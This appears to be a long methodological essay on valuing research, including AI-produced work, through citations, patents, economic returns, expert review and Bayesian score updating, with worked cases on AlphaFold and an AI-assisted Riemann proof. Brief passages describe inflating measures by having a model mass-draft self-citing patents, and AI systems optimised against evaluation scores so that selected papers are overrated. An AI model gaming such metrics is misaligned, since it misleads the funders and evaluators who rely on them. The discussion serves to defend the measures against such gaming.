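Patents often cite scientific papers, and economists use these citations to trace research into products. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017), in *The dual frontier*, linked 4.8 million American patents to 32 million papers. They gave a paper a distance of 1 if a patent cites it, 2 if a paper at distance 1 cites it, and so on. Among papers that received at least one citation, 80% had a path to a later patent, and 61% of patents had a path back to a paper. Computer science papers tended to be close to patents and mathematics papers far from them.

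A chain of citations from a patent to a paper is weak evidence that the invention depended on the paper, particularly when the chain is long. If each paper cites 30 others, a patent that cites one paper can reach 30 papers at the next step, 900 at the second and 27,000 at the third. The invention probably depended on very few of them. Applicants and patent examiners also cite papers for legal reasons, such as showing what was already known, so even a direct citation doesn't prove that the inventor used the paper.

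An evaluator who wants a dollar figure for a paper could add up its shares of the patents that cite it:

value through patents = sum over citing patents of (patent value × share due to science ÷ number of papers cited).

If a patent is worth $10 million, cites ten papers and gets 10% of its value from science, dividing that share equally gives each paper an estimated value of $100,000. Both the 10% and the equal split are guesses. Doubling the percentage doubles the estimate, and one of the ten papers may have supplied the whole idea.

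### Do citations and economic value agree?

Poege, Harhoff and colleagues (2019) made the most direct comparison in *Science quality and the value of inventions*. They matched 4.8 million families of patents, each covering one invention in one or more countries, with 43 million publications. They ranked the patents by the quality of the science cited in them, measured mainly by how often those papers were cited.

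Patents linked to the highest-ranked science were about twice as valuable as patents linked to the lowest-ranked science, which were worth about as much as patents with no direct link to science. The pattern held for several measures of scientific quality and patent value, and was weaker but still present when a patent was linked to the science through another patent.

Citations and private value agree on average, but a factor of two between groups doesn't help much in judging individual papers, because patent values vary enormously. In the estimates by Kogan and colleagues, a few very valuable patents raise the mean to more than three times the median. Many patents based on little-cited science will be worth more than many based on highly cited papers. We also don't know that better science caused the higher value. Companies with good researchers may both read the best papers and produce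 the best inventions, and would perhaps have done well with weaker papers too.

A later test, *Public use and public funding of science* (Yin, Dong and colleagues, 2022), traced papers into government documents and news stories as well as patents. All three drew disproportionately on papers that other scientists cited heavily. The agreement is reassuring because civil servants, journalists and inventors have different reasons to cite research. But they may also come across famous papers more easily, which could explain part of the agreement.

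Both tests used research that people wrote, so they can't show whether the link holds for papers by AI systems trained to get cited.

### Returns to research as a whole

All these methods miss benefits that spread too widely to trace. Jones and Summers (2020) avoid the tracing problem in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* by considering the whole economy at once. Suppose a country spends a share x of its output on research and development in one year, and output is permanently higher by a fraction g as a result. At a discount rate r, a permanent gain of g is worth g/r today, so each dollar of spending returns

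g / (r × x).

With growth of 1.8% a year, a discount rate of 5% and spending of 2.7% of output, the return is 0.018 / (0.05 × 0.027), or about $13 per dollar.

This estimate assumes that research causes all growth and that its benefits arrive immediately. If research causes only half of growth, the return falls to $6.70 per dollar. If the benefits also take ten years to arrive, discounting reduces it to about $4.10. Jones and Summers tried many such adjustments and found it hard to get the return below $4. Including health benefits and gains to other countries can raise it above $20.

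The calculation is good evidence that research as a whole is worth paying for, but we can't use it to tell which research is, because it averages a few transformative results with a great many useless ones. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate the value of an AI system's results by multiplying its budget by 13. If AI doubled the number of papers without changing growth, the average benefit per paper would halve.

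Economists disagree about how much AI will change growth. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, contrast two forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by at most 0.66% over a decade. But Acemoglu left out AI's effects on science itself because he didn't expect them to be large within ten years, so his forecast is not evidence that AI-produced research has little economic value. Agrawal and colleagues take a middle position, in which AI speeds up the search for ideas and designs while human judgment and other bottlenecks limit the gain.

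### What the owner keeps

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus compared profits with productivity growth in American business from 1948 to 2001 and estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total gains from innovation. He estimated that they capture about 7% at first, and that competition then erodes their extra profits by about 20% a year. After ten years they keep less than 1% of that year's gains, and customers get nearly all the rest through lower prices and better products.

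If a result earns its owner $1 million and the owner keeps 2.2%, the total gain is $1 million / 0.022, or about $45 million. With the rounded figure of 2%, it is $50 million. But this ratio is an average for an entire economy over half a century, which Nordhaus inferred from aggregate profits without following any single invention. For single results it can be badly wrong:

| Result | Private gain | Private gain × 50 | Plausible social value |
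|---|---|---|---|
| A scheduling rule that only its owner uses | $70 million a year | $3.5 billion a year | About $70 million a year |
| A free dataset that thousands of laboratories use | $0 | $0 | Possibly millions |
| A trading program that beats rivals to a price change | $10 million | $500 million | Near zero |

The owner of the scheduling rule may pass some of the saving on to customers, but that only divides the $70 million differently. The social value becomes larger if other companies copy the rule. An evaluator who wants to get from private to social value has to do the accounting for each case:

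social value = owner's gain + users' gain − losses to everyone else.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists want these shapes because they help explain what a protein does and which drugs might bind to it. Agrawal and colleagues call AlphaFold the most celebrated example of AI in science, and it earned its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have published more than 200 million predicted structures for free.

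The largest claim about AlphaFold's value is stated in years of labour. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has said that finding one protein structure could take a student an entire PhD. At five years each, AlphaFold's 200 million structures come to a billion years of work. The world has around nine million researchers, so all of them would have had to work on nothing else for more than a century, which would never have happened. In the fifty years before AlphaFold, laboratories deposited fewer than 200,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive. Without AlphaFold, biologists would have done without nearly all of the 200 million structures, most of which are for proteins that few people will ever study.

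Measuring in money instead of years gives an equally strange answer. The organisation that runs the American part of the archive puts the average cost of an experimental structure at about $100,000. At that price, 200 million structures would cost $20 trillion, roughly a sixth of the world's annual economic output.

A better estimate starts from what users did differently. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a group that studies innovation policy, compared researchers who used AlphaFold 2 with others and found that users submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Clinical articles were also about twice as likely to cite research connected to AlphaFold 2. Comparing users with other real scientists is far more believable than assuming a counterfactual of a billion years of PhD work. However, the laboratories that adopted AlphaFold early may already have been more productive, and neither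 figure gives a value in money.

Estimating economic value from usage requires guessing how much each user benefits. Google DeepMind put the number of AlphaFold users at over three million in late 2025. If each saves ten hours a year, and an hour is worth $50, the benefit is $1.5 billion a year. It would be $300 million if each saved two hours, and $15 billion if each saved a hundred. User counts alone can't narrow this range. Afiaz, Ivanov and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Software Impact Designed for Biomedical Research*, point out that downloads only show how many people tried to get a program, and suggest counting repeat users or sessions longer than some minimum. They also warn that a tool with few users can still matter greatly to its field. A survey could ask a random sample of AlphaFold's repeat users what they would have done without it.

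The estimate also depends on what rivals would have achieved without AlphaFold. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, a somewhat less accurate system, on the same day in July 2021 as the AlphaFold 2 paper. Baker's group drew on AlphaFold results it had seen the previous year, and would have taken longer without them. If an equally good system would otherwise have arrived three years later, AlphaFold's own contribution, at $1.5 billion a year, would be $4.5 billion, however long people go on using predicted structures.

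None of this includes new medicines, which might turn out to be the largest benefit. A drug usually takes more than ten years to develop, so one that began with a structure from the 2022 release would normally reach patients in the 2030s. By then, it will be hard to say how much of the drug's value is due to AlphaFold.

### How economic estimates go wrong

Long delays can make good research look worthless. G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that number theory had no practical use, but in 1977 it became the basis of RSA encryption. An economic evaluation in 1960 would have found no revenue. Discounting lowers the estimated value further, because at 5% a year a dollar that arrives in forty years is worth only 14 cents today. If a result earns nothing but researchers in more applied fields have started using it, that is a sign that its revenue is lagging behind its value.

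Credit is difficult to divide because most inventions need many inputs. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, which would have cost $17 billion at $100,000 each, much of it public money. Estimating each input's value by asking what would have happened without it can count some of the benefit twice. In the model that Agrawal and colleagues use, scientific productivity is the product of four factors, for choosing questions, generating ideas, designing and testing. Suppose AI doubles productivity in designing and new laboratory equipment doubles it in testing, so that output rises from 1 to 4. Removing either one would reduce output to 2, so each seems responsible for a gain of 2. These gains add up to 4, but output rose by only 3. An evaluator can detect this double counting by adding up the benefits claimed by all contributors and comparing the sum with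 the total benefit.

A private gain may come at someone else's expense. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) describe a cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and cut the round-trip time for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Traders paid for it because the fastest one profits at the expense of the others, but investors as a whole gain very little from prices that move three milliseconds sooner. Similarly, when an AI system discovers a better trading strategy, the strategy makes a profit but may have almost no social value. One sign of such a gain is that rivals' profits fall but customers don't get lower prices or better products.

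Winning a race to be first in research may only make a result available slightly sooner. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI put its resources into the Navier-Stokes problem after hearing that others were exploring similar research. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that two of those others, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, announced a stronger solution on 20 November, 73 days after OpenAI's. At a discount rate of 5%, getting a permanent benefit 73 days sooner is worth about 1% of the benefit. If the other solution would have appeared on the same day regardless, OpenAI's proof would have to be worth $1 billion for its early arrival alone to justify spending $10 million. OpenAI presumably had other reasons, such as showing what its system could do.

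Some harmful results sell very well. OxyContin, Purdue Pharma's slow-release version of the painkiller oxycodone, brought in more than $30 billion while contributing to an epidemic of addiction. Judged by revenue, it would have been among the most valuable pharmaceutical innovations of its time. The harm showed up in hospital records, deaths and lawsuits, but not in sales figures. Evaluators therefore need data on the effects on people other than the buyer and the seller and, in medicine, on the buyers' health.

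AI also makes patents easier to write, which could inflate every measure that counts them. A company could have a model draft a thousand applications around one invention, each citing the company's own papers. The papers would then appear to have led to a thousand inventions. The formula of Kogan and colleagues is slightly less vulnerable to this, because it divides the share-price reaction by the number of patents granted that day, but the company can spread its grants over many weeks. Evaluators should check how many of the patents are licensed outside the company and how many the owner renews when the first fee is due. They should also count patents on the same invention as one.

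Company valuations can depend heavily on hoped-for future income. In January 2024, AlphaFold's commercial sister company, Isomorphic Labs, signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis that were widely reported as worth nearly $3 billion. The two drug companies paid $82.5 million upfront, under 3% of that amount. The rest depends on whether the projects reach agreed milestones, and most drug projects fail. An evaluator should count money already paid separately from payments that depend on future results. Money from customers is also better evidence than money from investors, particularly if the customers buy again after the first year.

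### The Riemann hypothesis, a result without a price

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to Williams, the proof that Alpöge found with Claude is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day after its release, in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

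Most of the methods in this section can't be applied here. Nobody can own a theorem or charge for using it, so there is no revenue, patent or licence to value. The $1 million prize doesn't measure the value of this particular result, because it is the same for the other six Millennium Prize Problems. The labour equivalent is undefined, because generations of mathematicians had tried to prove the theorem and failed.

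Learning that the hypothesis is true also has little direct economic value, because nearly everyone already believed it. Suppose an engineer had designed a product assuming the hypothesis was true, was 99% sure of it, and would have lost $10 million if it was false. Before the proof, finding out would have been worth at most 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, and since the hypothesis turned out to be true, the engineer's plans don't change.

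Mathematicians wanted a proof mainly because they expected it to require new ideas that would be useful elsewhere. Williams quotes Terence Tao as being "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" to settle the question. So far the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains such ideas. To recognize a solution, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires broad acceptance based on understanding as well as correctness, and it expects this proof to be arduous to understand.

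A human proof may also exist. Mathematicians are checking a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with colleagues months earlier. If it is correct, people would soon have learned that the hypothesis is true anyway, and the draft might be easier to learn from. The value of Alpöge's 17-million-line proof would then depend on what it contains that Masullo's does not. For now, an evaluator should record the economic value of Alpöge's proof as unknown, not as zero.

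## Combining the three measures and updating the estimate

An evaluator often has to judge a result before most of the evidence exists. A funder can't wait until 2035 to find out whether a 2026 result earned anything, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis may never earn anything. The evaluator therefore needs an estimate that is available within weeks, changes as evidence arrives, and includes a record of its uncertainty.

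The evaluator first checks whether a result is correct and sets it aside if it isn't. For a result that passes, the evaluator estimates its worth from expert review, then updates the estimate with citations and later with economic evidence, using the standard formula for averaging noisy measurements.

### Correctness as a gate

If correctness is only one mark among several, high marks elsewhere can make up for a false result. A paper with a wrong proof might get 0 out of 10 for correctness and 9 for both novelty and importance. Its average of 6 would put it ahead of a correct paper with 5 for everything. Making correctness a pass-or-fail requirement prevents this.

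King (2026) argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that review by another language model is not enough to accept a machine's claim. Where possible, a trusted proof assistant should check a proof, someone independent should rerun a computation from the preserved code and data, and an empirical claim should be replicated. Lu, Karanjai and colleagues (2026) propose in *Rethinking Publication* that journal reviewers first certify that the work is sound, whoever or whatever produced it, and then separately grade whether it went beyond what an automated system could have done at the time.

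The gate should apply to each claim separately, because a paper can be right about one and wrong about another. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, describe the case of A-Lab, an automated laboratory that makes inorganic materials. Its developers initially reported making 41 novel compounds from 58 targets, but critics disputed both the identification of the compounds and their novelty. A later correction retained 40 syntheses, of which 36 were confirmed and four were inconclusive. According to the correction, the compounds were new to the prediction platform but not necessarily new to science. So the 36 confirmed syntheses pass the gate, the other four are undecided, and the claim of scientific novelty does not pass.

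For open cases, the evaluator can record the probability that the result is correct, such as "70% likely to be correct", next to an estimate of its value if correct. It is better to keep the two numbers separate, because a failed replication should lower the probability, while a disappointing citation count should lower the estimated value.

Some false results will pass the check. For example, if 30% of a system's results are false, and the check catches 90% of these but wrongly fails 5% of the correct ones, about 4% of the results that pass will be false. The evaluator should therefore be willing to withdraw a pass years later.

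### Updating the estimate

Suppose that, among results that pass, worth follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A work at +1 is then better than about 84% of the others. Each measure gives a reading, which is the work's worth plus random noise with standard deviation σ. A reading with less noise should count for more, so the formula weights it by its precision, 1/σ²:

new precision = old precision + 1/σ²

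new estimate = (old precision × old estimate + reading/σ²) / new precision

new standard deviation = 1/√(new precision)

This example uses invented noise standard deviations of 1.2 for expert review, 1.0 for citations and 0.7 for economic value.

Before any evidence arrives, the estimate is 0 and its precision is 1. The experts' reading is +1.5, with a precision of 1/1.2² = 0.69. The new estimate is (0.69 × 1.5)/1.69 = 0.61, and its standard deviation is 1/√1.69 = 0.77.

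Some years later, citations give a reading of +0.2 with a precision of 1, which lowers the estimate to (1.69 × 0.61 + 0.2)/2.69 = 0.46. Finally, economic evidence gives a reading of −0.5 with a precision of 1/0.7² = 2.04, which lowers the estimate to (2.69 × 0.46 − 2.04 × 0.5)/4.74 = 0.05.

| Evidence so far | Latest reading | Estimate | Standard deviation | Chance of being above average | Chance of being in the top tenth |
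|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| Experts | +1.5 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 79% | 19% |
| Experts and citations | +0.2 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 78% | 9% |
| All three | −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 54% | 0.4% |

The citations lower the estimate even though they are slightly above average, because the expert reviews had led the evaluator to expect more. But the chance that the work is above average hardly changes, since the estimate also becomes more certain. The chance that the work is outstanding falls by half. An evaluator who recorded only the estimates would miss this difference.

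To use the formula, an evaluator has to convert raw data into readings. Traag (2022), in *Citation models and research evaluation*, reviews evidence that a paper's citations, divided by the average for its field and year, roughly follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithm roughly follows a bell curve, with mean −0.65 and standard deviation 1.14. A paper with 61% of its field's average citations is therefore (ln 0.61 + 0.65)/1.14 = 0.14 standard deviations above the middle, because a few highly cited papers pull the average well above the middle. Readings vary more than worth does, since they also contain noise, so the evaluator multiplies by √(1 + σ²), or 1.41 for citations, and gets the reading of +0.2 in the example. Papers without any citations need separate treatment, because zero has no logarithm.

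If a kind of evidence is missing, the evaluator should leave the estimate unchanged. Entering a zero for missing economic evidence would lower the estimate from 0.46 to 0.26 and make it look more certain, even though there was no new evidence.

The noise also depends on the type of work. Revenue is a poor guide to the worth of a theorem, so an evaluator might reasonably set the economic noise to 3 instead of 0.7. The reading of −0.5 would then lower the estimate only from 0.46 to 0.42. Citations are noisier after six months than after six years. Traag recommends this kind of averaging for researchers at the start of their careers, because a few papers without citations, or one early success, can otherwise lead to extreme conclusions.

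A weakness of the formula is that the standard deviation doesn't depend on whether the readings agree. Readings of +3, 0 and −3 would still give a standard deviation of 0.46. The evaluator should therefore check how surprising each new reading is. Before the economic evidence arrived, the evaluator in the example would have predicted a reading of 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.93. The actual reading was about one standard deviation lower, which is unremarkable. A reading three standard deviations away would suggest that a noise figure is wrong or that the measures aren't tracking the same thing. For instance, researchers may love a result that nobody else can use, and an average of its scientific and practical impact would then not describe either one accurately.

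For every important result, King suggests keeping the prior, the data, the updated probabilities, the assumptions about measurement and how much the conclusion depends on them. He also argues that new versions should not erase old ones. If the evaluator in the example keeps all four rows of the table, a later reader can see that the expert reviews were more favorable than the rest of the evidence. After a few hundred such records, the evaluator can estimate how noisy expert reviews are.

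### When reviews and citations share an error

The example assumes that errors in the three measures are unrelated. If the experts and the citing authors make the same mistake, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. For two measures with noise σ₁ and σ₂ whose errors correlate at ρ, the joint information, meaning the precision they add together, is

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²)).

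If their errors are unrelated, expert review and citations add 0.69 + 1 = 1.69 to the precision of the estimate. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the two measures add only (1.44 + 1 − 1.2)/(1.44 × 0.75) = 1.15. Citations alone would add 1.00, so the expert review adds 0.15 instead of 0.69. The estimate after both readings becomes 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.68, instead of 0.46 and 0.61.

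Reviews and citations can share errors because reviewers help decide where a paper appears, which can affect how often it is cited. *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations* (Traag, 2019) measures this effect by following papers that were first available as preprints. It assumes that each paper attracts citations at its own rate, and that publication multiplies this rate by a factor specific to the journal. If a paper attracts citations faster once it is in a journal, the journal probably caused some of the increase. Traag reports that where a paper appears does affect how often others cite it.

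Suppose reviewers overrate a paper, and it gets into a journal that doubles its citations. Its citation reading rises by 0.86 even though its worth hasn't changed, and the citations seem to confirm the reviewers' mistake. An evaluator can partly avoid this by counting only citations from before the paper was accepted. Many AI papers stay on preprint servers, so the journal effect may matter less for them, but a good review can also bring a preprint publicity.

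Researchers disagree about what it means when reviews and citations agree. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014), a study of a service in which experts recommend published papers, says that a high correlation between recommendations and citations would mean that both measure similar things. Traag points out that the journal a paper appears in could influence both its reviews and its citations. In several studies, the correlation between expert judgments and citations nearly disappeared when the researchers compared papers only with others in the same journal.

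This could mean that the journal's name sways reviewers. It could also mean that good papers get into good journals and that publication there then brings citations, in which case the journal might be a better guide to quality than the citations. The data fit both explanations because nobody can observe quality directly. I think Traag's caution is right, and that a correlation between two proxies can't by itself validate either.

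Shared errors also limit what an evaluator gains from adding reviewers. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If n reviewers are equally noisy and their errors correlate at ρ, they are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. At ρ = 0.5, ten reviewers are equivalent to 1.8 independent reviewers and a hundred to 1.98. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) similarly describes correlation as causing a constant loss that adding experts doesn't reduce. This matters most for automated reviewers, since copies of one model may make nearly the same errors.

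### Estimating the noise from older papers

An evaluator can start replacing the invented noise figures with real ones by using human-written papers from ten or twenty years ago, which already have reviews, citations and some economic evidence.

Repeated reviews give a first estimate of the experts' noise, σ. If two independent panels' scores correlate at r, then σ² = (1 − r)/r. The average of three ICLR reviews has a reliability of about 0.41, which gives a σ of 1.2, the same as the invented figure. But this method misses errors that the panels share. If all reviewers overrate fashionable topics, for example, their scores agree and the estimate of σ is too low.

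*Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review* (2018) faced the same difficulty with Britain's national research assessment. In its model, each paper has an unobservable value that reviewers perceive with some error. The size of this error is uncertain, so the analysis uses three scenarios for it.

With three measures, an evaluator can get further by comparing them in pairs. If their errors are unrelated, the share of the variation in expert scores that reflects worth is

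(correlation of experts with citations × correlation of experts with economic value) / correlation of citations with economic value.

Suppose these correlations are 0.45, 0.52 and 0.58 in a set of older papers. The share for experts is then 0.45 × 0.52/0.58 = 0.40, which again gives a σ of about 1.2. The same calculation gives a σ of 1.0 for citations and 0.7 for economic value.

But this method fails badly if the errors are related. Suppose the true noise figures are still 1.2, 1.0 and 0.7, but the errors of experts and citations correlate at 0.5. Experts and citations now correlate at 0.72 instead of 0.45, and the method produces the following estimates:

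| Measure | True noise | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| Citations | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Economic value | 0.7 | 1.18 |

The most accurate measure now looks the least accurate, because the other two share an error that makes them agree with each other. More papers would not help, since three correlations are not enough to determine three noise levels and a shared error. The evaluator needs an outside check, such as an audit in which independent specialists spend weeks on each work in a random sample, without seeing the original reviews or the citation counts.

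Existing data show that the noise varies by field. *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* (2020) compared citations with expert reviews in Italy's national assessment. Overall, citations agreed with reviewers about as well as two reviewers agreed with each other. In physics, however, the typical gap between citations and reviewers was about twice the gap between two reviewers, so the field seems to need its own noise estimates.

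Figures from human papers may not apply to AI papers. Good writing is weaker evidence of careful work when an AI system wrote the paper, so expert ratings of AI papers may be noisier and may also be biased. If experts overrate a system's papers by 0.5 on average, the first estimate in the example is 0.2 too high. Adding reviewers increases this error, because the formula then gives more weight to the biased ratings.

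Shared errors are probably more common too, because the system that wrote a paper, the automated reviewer and the assistant that later suggests the paper to other authors may all run on the same model. Older papers with good economic evidence are also an unusual group, since most of them had practical uses and some success.

An evaluator could start with the noise figures for human work, increase them for AI work, and replace them as audits of AI papers accumulate. For example, doubling the expert noise to 2.4 would lower the first estimate from 0.61 to 0.22. This seems reasonably cautious for a new system, at least until an audit justifies more trust.

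### Fixed weights

Many schemes skip all this and give each measure a fixed weight. Jiang's HindSight score, for example, gives 0.6 to citations and 0.4 to publication at a top conference. A paper published elsewhere therefore needs two-thirds as many citations as the most cited paper in the pool to match the score of an uncited paper from a top conference. If the weights were swapped, a paper published elsewhere would score lower than the uncited conference paper even if it were the most cited in the pool. Jiang did not test other weights, but he did test how the results depend on how similar an idea must be to a later paper to count as a match. The better system's average score was 1.1 times the other's at a lenient threshold and 3.8 times at a strict one.

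Traxia, the proposed publishing platform for AI agents, has a confidence score with three weights. It measures how reliable a work is, which is narrower than worth:

score = 0.4 × claim confidence + 0.35 × reproducibility + 0.25 × trace completeness.

Claim confidence is the average confidence attached to the work's claims. Reproducibility is the share of replication attempts that succeeded, with more weight for attempts that followed the original closely. Trace completeness is the share of claims with a full chain of reasoning that software can check. In Dogah's example, about social media use and depression among students in Ghana, the three components are 0.796, 0.5 and 1, and the score is 0.743.

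The 0.5 for reproducibility is the default for a work that nobody has tried to replicate. A work that ten of twenty laboratories had managed to replicate would also get 0.5, although much more would be known about it. A single replication also has too much influence. Success would raise the score from 0.743 to 0.918, and failure would lower it to 0.568. The change would be the same however loosely the attempt followed the original, because the attempt's weight cancels out when there is only one.

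Dogah acknowledges that the weights still need tuning, but says that moderate changes to them will not reverse rankings. According to the paper, two works keep the same order for any weights from 0.3 to 0.5 for claim confidence, 0.25 to 0.45 for reproducibility and 0.15 to 0.35 for trace completeness, as long as the differences between their components add up to more than 0.05.

This is not true. Suppose one work is ahead of another by 0.2 on claim confidence, behind by 0.2 on reproducibility and equal on trace completeness. The absolute differences add up to 0.4, far above the threshold.

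| Weights | Lead of the first work |
|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 (default) | 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.35 = +0.01 |
| 0.3, 0.45, 0.25 (within the permitted ranges) | 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.45 = −0.03 |

The claim fails because large differences in opposite directions can nearly cancel. Each weight can move by at most 0.1, and the weights must still add up to 1. The most damaging change therefore moves 0.1 of weight from the component where the leader is furthest ahead to the one where it is furthest behind. The ranking holds if the lead is greater than 0.1 × (largest difference − smallest difference). In the example, that threshold is 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.04, and the lead is 0.01. A work that is ahead on every component stays ahead under any positive weights.

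The updating formula also uses weights. In the first example, the final estimate gives 15% of the weight to experts, 21% to citations, 43% to economic value and 21% to the starting assumption that the work is average. If the noise figures for experts and economic value were swapped, the same readings would give an estimate of 0.62 instead of 0.05. The formula is no less sensitive to its weights than a fixed-weight score. Its advantage is that its weights depend on noise, which audits can measure, while a fixed weight of 0.4 may only reflect someone's opinion or a deliberate choice to encourage some behaviour.

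Weights can also change with a work's age without a full statistical model. Waltman and Traag (2017), in *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles*, describe how Italy's assessment did this. When an article's citations conflicted with its journal's impact factor (the journal's average citation rate), the assessors gave more weight to the journal for recent articles and to citations for older ones. Letting weights depend on age is a good idea because recent articles have had little time to collect citations, but it doesn't make up for combining unsuitable measures. *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (2018) advises against grading papers by the combination of citation and journal measures that Italy used for 2011–2014.

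### Whether to have a single score at all

Many people who study research evaluation would object to combining the three measures into one score. King wants separate reports on correctness, novelty, significance, autonomy, cost, safety and several other qualities, because a single score hides trade-offs. For example, it can hide that a highly autonomous system is scientifically weak, or that a scientifically capable one is unsafe. Zheng and colleagues similarly assess scientific outcome, computing cost and human effort together without assuming that one set of weights suits everyone.

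Two well-known statements support this caution. The 2013 San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment objects to using the impact factor "as a surrogate measure of the quality of individual research articles" and asks publishers to provide a range of measures for each article. The Leiden Manifesto, ten principles published in Nature in 2015, says that numbers should support expert judgment and warns against false precision. Neither statement rules out a combined estimate, but reporting 0.05 without its standard deviation of 0.46 would be falsely precise.

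Some decisions require a ranking. A funder with money for six of eighteen proposals has to choose six, and a developer training an AI research system has to tell it which of two attempts was better. A committee that refuses to set weights still uses them implicitly when its members decide whether a novel but risky proposal beats a safe one. Those weights are harder to see and may differ between members.

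Waltman and Traag also question the Declaration's argument that a journal's average citation count reveals little about any one article because citations vary greatly within a journal. They imagine two journals with 100 articles each, of which 80 are of high value in journal A and 20 in journal B. If citations identify an article's value correctly 90% of the time, picking the 100 highly cited articles finds 90 of high value, while picking everything in journal A finds only 80. At 70% accuracy, the first method finds 70 and the second still finds 80. The group average therefore becomes more useful as the individual measure becomes noisier.

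The same reasoning applies to AI research systems. If audits show that a system's earlier papers average −0.4, an evaluator should start its next paper at −0.4 instead of 0. This penalizes a developer who has just fixed the system, so each new version should start with a larger standard deviation.

A funder can rank proposals and still be open about the uncertainty. In *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) model each score as the sum of the proposal's hidden quality, the assessor's strictness and noise. They then order proposals by expected rank instead of average score. A proposal's expected rank is 1 plus the sum, over all rivals, of the probability that the rival is at least as good. They tested the method on fellowship applications from February 2020, when the reliability of a single assessor's score ranged from 0.31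 to 0.50 across five panels.

Suppose a funder has to choose among three works whose evidence stopped at different stages of the first example:

| Work | Estimate | Standard deviation | Expected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (expert review only) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 1.70 |
| B (also citations) | 0.46 | 0.61 | 1.86 |
| C (all three measures) | 0.05 | 0.46 | 2.44 |

A ranks first, but the probability that it is really better than B is only 56%. Under Heyard and colleagues' method, a proposal enters a lottery if the plausible range of its rank overlaps the funding line. A funder with money for one work would draw lots between A and B and reject C. For political reasons, the foundation set the plausible range at the middle 50% of the probability, to keep the lottery groups small. A 95% range would have put many more proposals into the lottery.

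The best answer to the dispute seems to be for the evaluator to keep the separate measures on record, combine them only when a decision requires it, and publish the weights. If reasonable changes to the weights would reverse the order of the works, the evaluator treats them as tied. A training algorithm can't use a lottery to settle ties, but its developer can leave out pairs of attempts that are too close to rank.

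### When one work outweighs all the others

An informal experiment shows how hard it is to put works of very different value on one scale. An evaluator rated every project one researcher had posted on two online forums, first by intuition and then with a rubric of 0-to-4 scores. The unit was a "quality-adjusted research paper", and the reference examples ranged from a thousandth of a unit to a thousand units.

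Most projects got small fractions of a unit. One, a software tool for making estimates under uncertainty, got between 10 and more than 100 units, more than all the other projects combined. That figure rested on a guess about the average value of the roughly 17,000 models people had built with the tool.

The evaluator expected the rubric scores to multiply rather than add, since a project with no importance has no value however easy it is. But the first formula based on this idea gave results that clashed with intuition, so the evaluator tried others until one roughly matched. This weakens the rubric as a check on intuition, because the two ratings agree partly because the formula was chosen to make them agree. The researcher whose work was being evaluated also pointed out that nobody had interviewed any users, that no project had received a negative score, and that evaluators have reasons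 to be kind to people they know. The researcher would have paid about $1,000 for the report as it was, and at least $10,000 for one that was reliably correct.

If worth really varies this much, the scale in the updating formula should be logarithmic, so that each additional point multiplies worth by some factor. The uncertainty then affects the decision directly. Suppose each point is a factor of ten, and the worth of a typical work is 1. With an estimate m and standard deviation s, the expected worth is

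exp(2.3m + 2.65s²).

A work that nobody has looked at has an expected worth of 14 typical works, because a few works are worth hundreds or thousands. In the first example, the expected worth is 20 after expert review, 7.7 after citations and 1.9 after the economic evidence. After citations, the work has a better-than-even chance of being worth more than a typical work, but its expected worth is lower than that of an unread one. Its chance of being worth at least 100 typical works is 0.6%, compared with 2.3% for the unread work.

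These figures depend heavily on the assumed factor of ten. With a factor of two, the same work would still be ahead of an unread one after the citations are taken into account. But if a few works matter as much as the experiment suggests, a funder looking for them should spend more of its reviewing time on works it knows little about, and less on confirming that a paper is decent.

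## Protecting the measures when AI systems are optimised against them

The formula for combining measures assumes that their errors are accidental. This assumption is unreasonable when a developer trains an AI research system on the combined estimate, or has it write thousands of papers and keeps the one with the highest estimate. The more papers the developer chooses from, the more overrated the chosen paper usually is.

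### What selection does to a score

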